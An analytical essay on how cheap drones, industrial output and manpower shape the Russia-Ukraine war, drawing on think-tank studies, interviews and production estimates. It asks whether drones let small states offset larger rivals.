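# Drones, Industrial Mass and State Size: What the War in Ukraine Shows

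## The question and the idea of precise mass

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had at least three times as many people and a much larger arsenal. The war has since become one of attrition, in which each side tries to destroy people and equipment faster than the other can replace them. Cheap drones inflict many of the losses. By late 2026, Russia's army is shrinking. Saillofest (2026), in *L'armée russe a-t-elle assez d'hommes pour continuer la guerre ?*, reports that Russia has lost more men than it recruited in every month since May. Recruitment is also falling, according to a count by Janis Kluge, a specialist on Russia's economy, cited by Cole (2026) in *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses*. Kluge counts 327,000 recruits so far this year, against 371,000 at the same point in 2025.

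Ukraine may have used drones to make up for its smaller population, in which case other small states (those with few people compared with their likely enemy, however rich or advanced) might do the same. But Russia builds the same weapons in huge numbers, and a technology that both sides have need not favour the smaller one. Russia's army could also be shrinking because President Vladimir Putin has so far refrained from ordering another mobilisation, which leaves it heavily dependent on volunteers who will sign up for money. A large state can run short of soldiers in this way while it still has plenty of people. The military analyst Michael Kofman (2026), in *Ukraine's War of Endurance*, warned that Moscow was not running out of men and that earlier predictions of Russian exhaustion had proved wrong.

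### People, output and skill

Writers on drones and national power often conflate three resources: people, industrial output and technical skill. People are the soldiers a state can recruit and keep replacing. Industrial output, or industrial mass, is the weapons it can keep building through a long war. Technical skill is the ability of the engineers who design the weapons, the crews who operate them and the staffs who coordinate the two.

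Which of these a machine could replace depends on the type of machine, and the word "drone" is too broad to identify the type. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, discussed the problem in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk. He complained that people use "drone" for cruise missiles, weapons that circle until they find a target, surveillance aircraft and aircraft that fire weapons of their own.

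Four kinds of weapon or attack matter most in Ukraine. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap attack drone steered using the picture from its camera. It is used mostly in the kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones find and hit most things that move. Kofman says this zone reaches ten to twelve miles from the front line. A one-way attack drone flies much further and is destroyed when it hits its target. The best known is Iran's Shahed, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran. Middle strike means attacks roughly 30 to 300 km behind the front, on supplies, air defences, headquarters and reserves. An interceptor drone is a cheap drone that brings down other drones.

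Autonomy, a machine's ability to do part of its task without human steering, is used mostly in the last stretch of an attack, where jamming tends to cut the pilot's radio link. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of the *Economist* and the other guest in Schneider's interview, had asked Ukrainian FPV operators how often they hit their targets. A highly trained pilot in an elite unit might hit 70 to 75 percent of the time, and an average pilot perhaps 15 to 20 percent. Joshi said the rate rises above 80 percent, after about 30 minutes of training, with software that recognises the target and steers the drone for the final few hundred metres, or in some cases two kilometres.

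An average pilot at those rates uses five to seven drones per hit, compared with about 1.25 at an 80 percent hit rate. This sort of autonomy therefore mainly replaces the pilot's skill, though it also gets more hits from the same factory output. It reduces the number of people needed much less, because, as Kofman points out, most systems still need a crew, maintenance and supplies.

Joshi's figures for the software describe what its developers were achieving, and may overstate how well it works. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, is less optimistic. He writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often fall short of expectations in battle. The two accounts can both be right, because full autonomy is more ambitious than guidance over the last few hundred metres.

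### Forecasts from before the invasion

The argument that cheap weapons help small states is older than the war in Ukraine. In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, T. X. Hammes (2016), a retired US Marine at the National Defense University, predicted that small, smart and cheap weapons would give smaller powers capabilities that only major powers used to have. He expected these weapons to defeat today's costly ships and planes, just as cheaper aircraft sank the battleships that navies had kept improving at great expense.

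Hammes had an answer for each of the three resources. Drones that recognise their own targets would need no pilots and would not be vulnerable to jamming. A single Chinese truck with a crew of two could already carry and launch 18 attack drones, so launching large numbers need not take many people. For output he relied on 3D printing. A factory with a hundred fast printers, each making a hundred drones a day, could produce 10,000 daily, and industrial robots could assemble them. Three years later, *The Melians' Revenge* (Hammes, 2019) applied the idea to small front-line states such as the Baltics, which Hammes thought could mount a formidable defence against Russia for a modest investment.

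A good deal of this has held up. Hammes predicted that defence would dominate, as it did between 1863 and 1917, when anyone moving above ground within range was easy to kill. He also predicted that numbers would matter again and that industrial mobilisation would return. Those last two predictions are hard to reconcile with his main one. If numbers decide wars and industry has to mobilise, the state with more industry ought to win, unless production becomes so easy that everyone has enough. The printers were supposed to make it that easy. Ukraine got cheap drones another way. Zagorodnyuk describes early conversions of Chinese-made drones and, later, simple designs that firms assemble quickly from commercial parts, which somebody still has to make.

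Andrea and Mauro Gilli concluded nearly the opposite, that drones would not redistribute military power. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that advanced weapons need laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them well also takes organisation and infrastructure. They checked this against loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. In their summary, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they wrote that one Reaper or Global Hawk, both large American drones, needs three to six hundred skilled people on the ground. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but learned to exploit them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006.

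An FPV drone does not take three hundred specialists to fly, and the forecast that high barriers would keep drones scarce has failed for small ones. A later study in which both took part has the same limit, since it concerns drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and offers little evidence about weapons cheap enough to lose by the thousand. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) answered Hammes by name with evidence from Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Drones there proved vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and depended on expensive supporting equipment and highly trained people, so they were unlikely to cancel a stronger army's advantages. The argument about organisation has held up better than the one about hardware.

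Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, comes closest to the question of small populations. Horowitz wrote that rich states such as Australia, Canada and many in Europe have trouble recruiting soldiers, so technologies that substitute capital for labour are highly attractive to them; Israel is the classic case. Horowitz did not predict that these states would overtake larger rivals, and attributed the bolder view, that AI and robotics could overcome the problems of a small population, to the Australian general Mick Ryan.

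Horowitz argued that much would depend on how easily the technology spreads. If military AI requires secret research or computing power that few can afford, rich countries will extend their lead. If it grows out of commercial products, many countries, including small ones, can copy it and nobody stays ahead for long. But armies with weapons of about equal quality may then go back to competing on quantity, which could put small states at a disadvantage.

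### Precise mass

Precise mass is Horowitz's term for accurate weapons that are cheap enough to use in very large numbers. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) gives the fullest account of why such weapons used to be rare. In the Second World War, fewer than one bomb in five fell within 1,000 feet of its target. From the late 1970s, the United States invested in accuracy to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers, and in 1991 it routed Iraq's large, experienced army with fewer than 200 American deaths.

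Horowitz and Schwartz give three reasons why few countries could follow. A state needed several technologies at once: satellites or aircraft to find the target, a bomber or submarine to carry the weapon, and a guided munition to hit it. Most of these were very expensive. The state also needed trained people and a doctrine for using everything together. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight technologies, from ballistic missiles to satellites, and found that the United States had held a strong lead since at least the late 1980s.

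They credit the change to better manufacturing, the spread of know-how about guidance, access to commercial satellites, and progress in autonomy and AI. Of the old barriers, these changes help a lot with cost and with finding targets, but little with organisation, except where autonomy shortens training. Horowitz seems to agree. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he told Lindsay that when everyone can mass-produce some sort of precision, "you can't just be big but not good, or good and not big", and that the winners in such periods are wealthy militaries that can also reorganise in time.

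Horowitz and Schwartz cite Ukraine as a weaker actor that has gained from drones. It ranks 57th in the world by the size of its economy and about 135th per head, yet it can make drones by the million. They add Iran, which lacks a modern air force, and the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that used Iranian designs to attack shipping in the Red Sea. The clearest gain is the ability to impose costs on an opponent. Horowitz estimates that the Houthi drones cost $20,000 to perhaps $50,000 each, and that the missiles the US Navy fired at them cost $2 million each. Ten such drones cost at most $500,000, while stopping nine of them with one missile each costs $18 million. Horowitz and Schwartz estimate that Russia can sustain its Shahed attacks on Ukraine even if only 10 or 20 percent get through. This cost advantage depends on the defender having no cheaper way to shoot the drones down, which is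 why interceptor drones matter.

These examples establish that weak actors can get precise weapons and hurt stronger opponents with them, but not that they can win a war. The statistical work does not establish that either, because it measures how sophisticated a country's weapons are but not how many it has.

Horowitz and Schwartz think a military needs both cheap and expensive weapons. Even the United States can buy only a limited number of missiles at $2 million each, so it also needs large numbers of cheap weapons. But submarines and stealthy aircraft still survive where an enemy cannot find them, and the two kinds of weapon work together, with cheap drones overwhelming the defences so that the expensive weapon can strike the main target. Horowitz and Schwartz wrote this as advice to Washington. A small state would find it hard to follow, because it will struggle to afford submarines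 and stealth aircraft.

### The dispute over a "revolution"

Horowitz does not much like the word "revolutionary". He told Lindsay that American strategists spent the 1990s arguing over whether precision weapons had brought a "revolution in military affairs", and that the argument stalled over how to define the word. Zagorodnyuk revives the phrase and defines it. For him, new technology must produce new ways of fighting, alter how states generate and use military power, and force lasting changes on their armed forces. In such a revolution, armies that keep to the old methods stop getting results.

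He thinks Ukraine meets that standard. Western armies plan to win control of the air and then move freely on the ground. Over Ukraine, a force that dominates the upper layers of the air still cannot clear out the small drones near the ground. Ukrainian units also share data from drones, sensors and soldiers through a common digital system called Delta, sometimes passing a target to a weapon within seconds. Troops who gather for an attack therefore usually take losses before they meet the enemy's ground forces, and Russia has largely replaced big formations with assault groups of a few soldiers.

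Kofman had made the sceptical case two months earlier. He wrote that, despite the talk of revolution, both armies still struggle with manpower, munitions, command and industrial mobilisation. In his account, fortifications push attackers into narrow corridors, minefields hold up their vehicles, artillery pins them down or scatters them, and drones then inflict many of the losses. Counting kills by weapon would therefore overstate what drones could do alone. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical essay on uncrewed war, makes the related criticism that Western countries have put too much faith in machines replacing human mass, partly out of cultural bias.

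Zagorodnyuk concedes that armies still need armour and artillery but considers this beside the point. The two men disagree less than the word "revolution" suggests. They differ over whether an army should rebuild its doctrine around drones or add them while it still has to solve its older problems. On the evidence so far, Ukraine has had to do both.

Whether drones count as a revolution may not matter much for state size. Zagorodnyuk says that railways and the telegraph left the basic logic of battle largely intact. Yet Horowitz uses the same inventions to show how Prussia, which had invented neither, beat France in 1870 and reset the European balance of power, so a change can shift power between states without being a revolution. If both sides copy a change, it can shift little power even when it transforms tactics. Zagorodnyuk finds that drones favour defence, at least for now. This helps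 a small state that only has to hold its ground, but it helps a large state just as much when it is holding ground it has taken, as Ukraine found in its failed offensive of 2023.

### Ukraine as a test case

Ukraine is an imperfect test of what small states can do because it is small only compared with Russia. It had around 40 million people before the invasion, and Russia is the only European country with more territory. Kofman cites an estimate by the Finnish Black Bird Group that Russia seized roughly 1,780 square miles of Ukraine in 2025. That is less than one percent of Ukraine, but the same area would be about a tenth of Estonia.

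The war is between two coalitions as much as between two populations. Kofman lists Western intelligence, equipment, capital and technology among the things that have helped Ukraine offset Russia's advantages, and European governments now pay for continued American support. Russia inherited a large reserve of Soviet equipment, and Kofman doubts that it would still be in the war without help from China, North Korea and, to a lesser extent, Iran.

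Ukraine also differs from the states Horowitz had in mind in 2018, which had plenty of capital and few workers. It is poor by European standards and much of its capital is foreign, so its record is only indirect evidence of what countries such as Singapore or Norway could do. The Baltic states that Hammes discussed would be a closer match, but even there he expected the cheap defence to work best alongside the forces of other NATO members.

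## Building drones by the million: factories, parts and money

At the end of 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would build a million drones a year. By his own account, the plan met a lot of scepticism. Ukraine assembled around 600,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) estimates that the country made about four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025. In July 2026, Zelensky said Ukraine was producing drones at a rate of ten million a year and aimed to reach 20 million if foreign partners help (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

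These numbers are not directly comparable, because the first counts only FPV drones and the later ones include other machines. Estimates for 2026 also differ. Horowitz and colleagues expected five to six million. In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the year's output at eight to nine million FPV drones, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, according to РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). None of these figures is audited, and the government has a reason to give high numbers because it is asking its allies for money. Even the lowest estimate is roughly eight times the figure for 2023.

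According to the defence ministry's figures from October 2026, its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers (2026) reports these figures in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the headline contains two errors. Growth to 3.7 times the old level is a rise of 270 percent, and the ministry was counting deliveries to one agency rather than production. Deliveries can grow faster than production if the agency takes over purchases that army units and volunteers used to make. Multiplying the four million drones made in 2025 by 3.7 would give nearly 15 million, well above even Zelensky's figure.

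### Russia's output and its central orders

Most figures for Russia come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to stress the threat. Ukraine's General Staff said Russia planned to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than the year before. Ukrainian intelligence put the figure at 7.3 million, along with 7.8 million warheads, according to РБК-Україна. If those numbers and Firsov's are right, Ukraine's lead in FPV production this year is only about 10 to 30 percent.

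Russia also builds one-way attack drones on a large scale. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) cites a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate that Russia's order for 2026 is more than 100,000 drones, or about 275 a day. The agency says Russia is betting that this will exhaust Ukraine's air defence. In January Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, had said that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, 2026), so either the plan has slipped or he was counting other types too. *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) puts output of the newer, faster jet-powered Gerans at 2,000 a month, on top of a stock of about 10,000 drones with piston engines.

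Russia plans this production centrally. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked papers from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise the output of Shahed-type drones 78 percent by 2029. These figures imply a starting output of about 36,000 a year, so the order for 100,000 probably includes other types.

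Ukraine has relied on many competing firms, volunteers and army workshops. Feedback from the front lets them redesign a weapon in weeks rather than years, according to CEPA's *What Makes Ukrainian Defense Technology So Effective*. Small, scattered workshops are also hard to destroy from the air. But small firms also waste effort. Tollast reports that some production lines have produced very few fully working drones, and that quality improved a lot at the larger firms, which make 30,000 a month. Kyiv is now trying to reduce the number of FPV models and producers.

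The contrast is therefore smaller than it was. Competition suits FPV drones, because jamming can make a design useless within weeks. A Geran is larger and changes more slowly, so a few big plants can make it efficiently. Russia has also borrowed from the looser model. According to Tollast, the state arms maker Almaz-Antey introduced an FPV drone in 2022 that was apparently based on a Chinese racing drone, and left the Chinese maker's brand on the control station.

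### Motors, magnets, batteries and chips

Both armies buy many of their drone parts from China, which supplies about 80 percent of the world market for small multirotor drones. Tollast interviewed 18 specialists in 2025 about how hard it would be to do without these parts. They expected non-Chinese versions of some components to cost up to ten times as much.

The flight controller is the circuit board that turns a pilot's radio signals into commands for the motors. In 2025 a controller that met American rules against Chinese parts cost over $90 and the matching speed controller another $90, while a Ukrainian supplier sold a comparable Chinese pair for $70. Buyers often cannot tell where the chips on these boards come from, because many data sheets do not name the factory. In an American survey of 200 circuit board makers, 44 percent could not determine whether their products contained chips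 made in China. Chips from European companies may also be made there. STMicroelectronics, whose processors are standard in flight controllers, has expanded its production in China to keep costs down.

Motors are a harder problem because, although a hobbyist can build one by hand, an army needs tens of thousands that are cheap and all alike. Chinese factories have spent decades learning to make them that way. The motors also need strong permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China produces around 90 percent of the world's supply. Tollast and the drone specialist Michael Dewhirst estimate that the purchases announced by Ukraine and NATO could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. Europe expected to make about 2,000 tonnes in 2025, with the first orders going to carmakers.

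China has already used this position. In December 2024 it held back batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. It officially bans the export of drones for military use, yet its direct shipments of drones to Russia in the first half of 2024 were worth $14.5 million, 72 times what Kyiv bought directly. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because Ukraine bought mostly through resellers in other countries. Even so, the larger state can win a contest for parts by paying more. Ukrainians trying to buy Chinese fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot steer a drone without a radio link that can be jammed, said some sellers accepted their offer and then sold to a higher Russian bidder.

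Ukraine has tried to escape this dependence. Nearly all its drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but by 2025 only around 38 percent did, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Their wording describes a share of drones, not of parts or money, and does not specify how far down the supply chain they counted. The figure probably means that Ukrainian firms now assemble most of the main components themselves. It is hard to believe that the other 62 percent, about 2.5 million drones in 2025, contained no Chinese chips or magnets, given China's share of neodymium and Tollast's finding that even flight controllers assembled in Ukraine probably use Chinese-made processors. Assembling components themselves lets Ukrainian firms change a design without waiting for a supplier, but China could still cut off the parts and materials that go into those components.

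### Who pays

Ukraine's defence industry could make much more than the state can afford to buy. Horowitz and colleagues put its unused capacity at $25 billion to $40 billion, and cite a deputy defence minister who said in June that Ukraine could build 20 million drones a year if allies paid.

The largest source of new money is the European Union, which was then completing a two-year loan of €90 billion, with €6 billion set aside for drones. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports that Zelensky has also signed 11 "drone deals" with other countries, most recently Finland. He says the deals bring money and production capacity. Citing Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, Zelensky says Russia will spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027. That is well above the €6 billion the EU has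 set aside for all types of Ukrainian drone over two years.

But lack of money is only part of the problem. Powers reports that in October, €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Kyiv by the end of 2026 was still unspent. Ukraine had idle factories at the same time, which suggests that some of the delay lies in turning promises into contracts and payments.

A rich small state seems able to afford drones by the million. At $500 each, ten million FPV drones cost $5 billion, about one percent of Norway's yearly economic output. The true cost would be higher, because such prices often leave out labour, the pilot's equipment and the explosive. Norway could still pay without a foreign loan, but it would then face the shortage of parts.

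### What an advantage in numbers is worth

During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Erik Davis, a US Army colonel, applies them to cheap drones in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025).

Suppose one side has M units that each destroy p enemy units a day, and the other has N units that each destroy q. If every unit can aim at any enemy, the first side destroys pM units a day and loses qN. The fight is even when both sides lose the same fraction of their units each day, so pM/N = qN/M, or pM² = qN², which is Lanchester's square law. The larger force gains twice, because it fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A side outnumbered two to one therefore needs units that are each four times as effective. Under Lanchester's linear law, which fits one-on-one fighting or unaimed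 fire into an area, the condition is pM = qN, so the outnumbered side needs units only twice as effective.

The two laws give very different results even for a modest lead in numbers. If 150 units fight 100 equally good ones until the smaller side is destroyed, the larger side has about 112 left under the square law and 50 under the linear law.

Ukraine claims the same lead. In June 2026 Syrskyi said that Ukraine had 1.5 times as many FPV drones as Russia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* (2026). To offset this, each Russian drone would have to be 1.5 times as effective as a Ukrainian one under the linear law, or 2.25 times under the square law. Tollast gives 30 percent as a typical success rate for FPV attacks. If Ukrainian drones hit that often, Russian ones would have to hit 45 percent of the time under the linear law, or 67.5 percent under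 the square law, which is close to the rate Joshi heard from elite pilots.

The linear result is probably closer to the truth. The square law assumes that each side's units destroy the units shooting at them, so the smaller force fires less and less. FPV drones mostly attack soldiers and vehicles, and Ukraine's extra drones reduce Russia's drone fire only when they hit Russian drone crews or their supplies. The ratio also leaves out other weapons. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (2026) concludes that Russia will combine drones with traditional artillery, because small, precise weapons cannot do everything it needs.

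A more basic problem with Lanchester's model is that its units keep fighting until something destroys them, while an FPV drone usually attacks once. Davis therefore prefers the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US naval researcher who studied missile fights between ships. In a salvo, many weapons arrive together and the defender stops some of them. If the defender can stop 90, a salvo of 100 gets ten through and a salvo of 150 gets 60 through, so 50 percent more weapons do six times the damage. If the defender instead stops 90 percent however many arrive, the larger salvo gets 15 through, only 1.5 times as many as the smaller one. Extra weapons therefore help most when the defence runs out of interceptors, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks is Russia's aim. Hughes also found that a weaker force can beat a stronger one if it is spread out and strikes first.

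Because armies use drones up like ammunition, the number they can launch each day matters most. A state that began a war with a million drones and no factories would run out in 67 days if it launched 15,000 a day. Ukraine now launches roughly that many each day if Syrskyi's ratio applies to launches, as Euromaidan Press assumes. Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026, or over 10,000 a day, up from 2,330 a day in January 2025. The British Army's delivery of 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025 would last Ukraine about five hours at 15,000 a day.

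At the June launch rate, Russia would use about 3.6 million FPV drones in a year, about half its planned output. Ukraine would use about 5.4 million, less than 70 percent of Firsov's estimate of its output. Some drones fail in testing, some go to training or storage, and a shortage of crews can limit launches. The output figures may also be too high. Reported factory output alone therefore does not explain Ukraine's lead at the front.

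### China's advantage and a small producer

If industrial mass decides such a war, the strongest power may be China, which has so far only sold parts. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and at the defence arm of Airbus, argues in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026) that if machines do most of the fighting, the winner will be the country that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. Today, he writes, that country is China. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. It also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets that drone motors need.

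Urbanski adds that large states also have reasons to replace soldiers with machines. China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050, and Russia's was already in decline when it invaded Ukraine. Automation would therefore ease a shortage of people in large countries as well as small ones, and the large countries could buy more of it.

His magnet figures are better evidence than his robot figures, because factory robots mostly make things other than drones, and Ukraine reached millions of drones with scattered workshops. A big industrial economy does not guarantee cheap drones either. By mid-2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 through its main programme and received fewer than 3,000. The robot figures do illustrate a difficulty for small states. Germany installed about 50% more robots per person than China, but this would help little in a war of attrition, where the total matters.

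Taiwan's case casts doubt on the hope that technical skill can make up for size. Taiwan leads the world in making chips and is much richer than Ukraine. Yet Tollast expected it to produce only about 10,000 military drones in 2025, about as many FPV drones as Russia now launches in a day. Ukraine made some four million drones and other robotic systems that year, and China has reportedly ordered a million small drones for delivery by 2026. Taiwan's costs are high even in chips. A plant making the older types used in flight controllers costs 20 percent more to run there than in China, and Taiwanese firms can pay ten times the Chinese price for video-transmission chips.

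Taiwan might be able to build more drones than its low peacetime output suggests, since its army has ordered few and Ukraine also started from a small base. But Ukraine expanded while it could still buy Chinese parts, at least through resellers, and Taiwan would be fighting China. A Baltic state would be better placed, since its likely enemy is Russia and its allies could send supplies overland, but it would still need parts. Latvia and Britain lead a coalition that aims to give Ukraine a million drones, and Tollast thinks doing this without any Chinese components would be a major challenge. New suppliers need years of steady orders before they can match Chinese prices, so a small state would have to start buying from them well before a war. Poland, now the largest importer of Taiwanese drones, has begun to do this.

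## How many people a drone force needs

Few soldiers now hold Ukraine's front, which is about 1,200 km long. After a trip there that ended in March 2026, Kofman estimated on the War on the Rocks podcast that Ukraine had 15 or more infantry per kilometre on average (*Update from the Battlefield*, 2026). He said he had often seen nine men in three positions about 250 metres apart. The host, Ryan Evans, compared this with a thousand soldiers per kilometre on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, and Kofman agreed.

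At 15 per kilometre, about 18,000 infantry hold the whole line at any one time. Evans's comparison overstates the fall in troop density since the 1940s, because he seems to have counted troops of all kinds, while Kofman counted only infantry on the line. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), a RUSI study based on visits to Ukrainian brigades, puts the country's defence forces at about 800,000 people, including police and border guards. Less than a quarter of them were available for combat. That is at most about 165 per kilometre, so the fall is closer to sixfold than to the 67-fold that Evans's comparison suggests.

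The line is also thin because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres. Frontline units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and analysts put the overall shortage at 300,000. Drones allow Ukraine to hold the line with so few soldiers. If commanders had more, they would probably add some to the line, but they could not add very many, because drones quickly find and attack any concentration of troops.

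As a second piece of evidence that drones save manpower, Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. On those figures, the average person in a drone unit inflicts at least 16 times as many casualties as the average person elsewhere in the force. But moving a soldier from the infantry to a drone unit would not multiply that soldier's effect by 16, because the other 80 percent includes people who supply the drone crews, defend them from air attack and hold the positions that Russian soldiers must cross open ground to reach.

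The drones' share of Russian equipment losses also depends on what other weapons Ukraine has. In early 2025, Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to drones, and gave the shortage of artillery as one of the main reasons. One brigade defending 18 km of front had four working howitzers. With more howitzers, it would have hit more targets with shells, and the drones' share would have been smaller even if they had performed equally well.

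### The people behind one attack

In February 2026, Kofman wrote that drone warfare "is still manpower-intensive". Watling and Reynolds's description of how a Ukrainian brigade organises an FPV attack helps explain why.

An FPV attack usually starts with another drone, a small quadcopter or a longer-range reconnaissance aircraft with its own crew, which finds the target and watches it. Each battalion has to keep four to six drones in the air for its headquarters, most of them to follow the fighting and the rest to search for targets. Their video goes to battalion and brigade command posts, where an intelligence officer, an officer responsible for artillery and drone strikes, and a representative of the commander decide how to respond. Before the FPV pilot can launch, other specialists track Russian jamming to work out when and where a radio-controlled drone can get through. Sometimes Ukraine's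 own jammers also have to pause first, or artillery has to hit the Russian ones.

More people work behind the crew. Zagorodnyuk describes units with their own repair shops, stocks of components and small production lines, and in some cases informal research teams. Others bring drones, batteries and explosives forward through the kill zone. Ukrainian brigades told Watling and Reynolds that they took about half their casualties in the rear. A year later, Kofman found that units increasingly reported more casualties in support and supply positions than among combat infantry. An army that moves people from trenches to drone teams therefore still has to replace many of them.

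Drone pilots are harder to replace than infantry because they need more training. Richard Drake, in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), says that an operator of a conventional remotely piloted weapon needs three to four weeks of training. Russia's newly contracted assault troops get about two, according to Kofman. Most of a pilot's skill comes after the course. By Joshi's figures, replacing an elite pilot with an average one reduces hits from the same drones by about three quarters. Pilots and technicians also have to keep learning, because software, sensors and radios need updating every six to 12 weeks to stay ahead of the enemy's countermeasures.

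Kofman adds that drone units often grow by recruiting people already in the military. If 1,000 soldiers transfer from the infantry to drone units, the army may fight better, but it still has the same number of people and its infantry units have 1,000 fewer. In *Rethinking Ukraine's Manpower Challenge*, Kevliuk, Favorska and Zagorodnyuk (2026) find that soldiers move to successful units in general, and warn that this drains the weaker ones.

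Drone units may enlarge an army by attracting people who would otherwise avoid service. The 412th "Nemesis" brigade, a drone unit that grew from a battalion, lets recruits negotiate their posting and terms of service before they join. Kevliuk and colleagues argue that Ukraine has enough people of military age but struggles to turn them into trained and motivated soldiers. Fedorov, the defence minister, said in January that around two million men were evading mobilisation. If five percent of them accepted a job in a drone unit, that would be 100,000 people. Nobody knows how many would, and Ukraine would still need to persuade others to join the infantry.

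### Drones per target

The number of people needed also depends on how many drones an attack takes. Kofman said in April that it often takes several drones to kill one soldier, 15 or more to stop a well-protected armoured vehicle, and 30 or more for a tank. He thought Ukraine was using 6,000 to 8,000 FPV drones a day, fewer in winter and more towards summer. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, gives a similar average for 2025 of more than 200,000 drones a month. Both figures are about half the 15,000 a day that Syrskyi's ratio implies for June 2026. The season may explain some of the difference, but the June figure could also be too high.

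Watling and Reynolds found in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their target, depending on the sector and the pilots' skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Destroying one vehicle therefore takes more than five drones on average if 40 percent reach their target, and more than ten if only 20 percent do.

Kofman's figures from 2026 are higher still. He was describing well-protected vehicles, and both armies had by then covered their vehicles with nets and other improvised armour, so the figures do not prove that drones had become less accurate. But they give no sign that better guidance had made such attacks possible with only a few drones. Tollast's 2025 estimate of a typical success rate, 30 percent, falls within Watling and Reynolds's range.

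Each failed attack uses up a crew's time as well as a drone. One Ukrainian officer told Watling and Reynolds that planning an FPV attack and immobilising a single tank had taken hours. On another occasion, he located three tanks with a drone and fired five BONUS shells, which release small munitions that seek out armoured vehicles. All three tanks were out of action within two minutes. Officers in several brigades, including two that used FPV drones exceptionally well, said they still needed artillery. A state with few people can sometimes save more labour by using scarce, expensive shells than by using FPV drones.

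### Two growing drone forces

Both armies are adding people as well as drones to their drone forces. Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces have 87,000 troops, and Moscow planned to raise another 96 battalions in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. Russia launched about 10,000 FPV drones a day in June, so the branch has eight or nine people for every FPV drone Russia launched each day. This ratio is rough because the branch also flies other drones, and ordinary Russian units launch FPV drones too. Still, it suggests that pilots are a small part of a drone force.

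Ukraine had no formal specialism for drone operators when the war began. According to Molloy, it now has separate military occupations for operating and supporting particular types of drone, drone companies within its brigades, and a branch of the armed forces for uncrewed systems. Syrskyi said in June that Ukraine had recruited 12,500 more people into drone units since January than Russia had. That difference equals more than two thirds of the roughly 18,000 infantry on the front line.

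The total size of Ukraine's drone force is unclear. Zagorodnyuk's 20 percent would mean about 160,000 people if he is counting all 800,000 members of the defence forces, or about 40,000 if he means only the 200,000 combat troops. Even the lower figure would probably exceed the number of infantry in forward positions.

### What autonomy has changed

Guidance for the last stretch of flight is the most common form of autonomy on attack drones. It mainly raises the hit rate, which could let a brigade make the same number of hits with fewer crews. But Ukrainian brigades have more targets than they can attack, so they are more likely to keep the crews and make more hits. The 80 percent hit rate that developers reported to Joshi is hard to reconcile with Kofman's figures for armoured vehicles, unless most drones still lack the guidance software or vehicles now survive many hits.

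A drone force would need fewer pilots if one person could control several drones. As Drake describes it, the operator would tell a group of drones to search an area or investigate a possible target, software would navigate and keep the drones apart, and the operator would approve any attack. Drake has a commercial interest in the idea, as he has headed the British arm of Anduril, which sells such software. But he concedes that most cheap drones still need at least one operator each, and many uncrewed systems need several.

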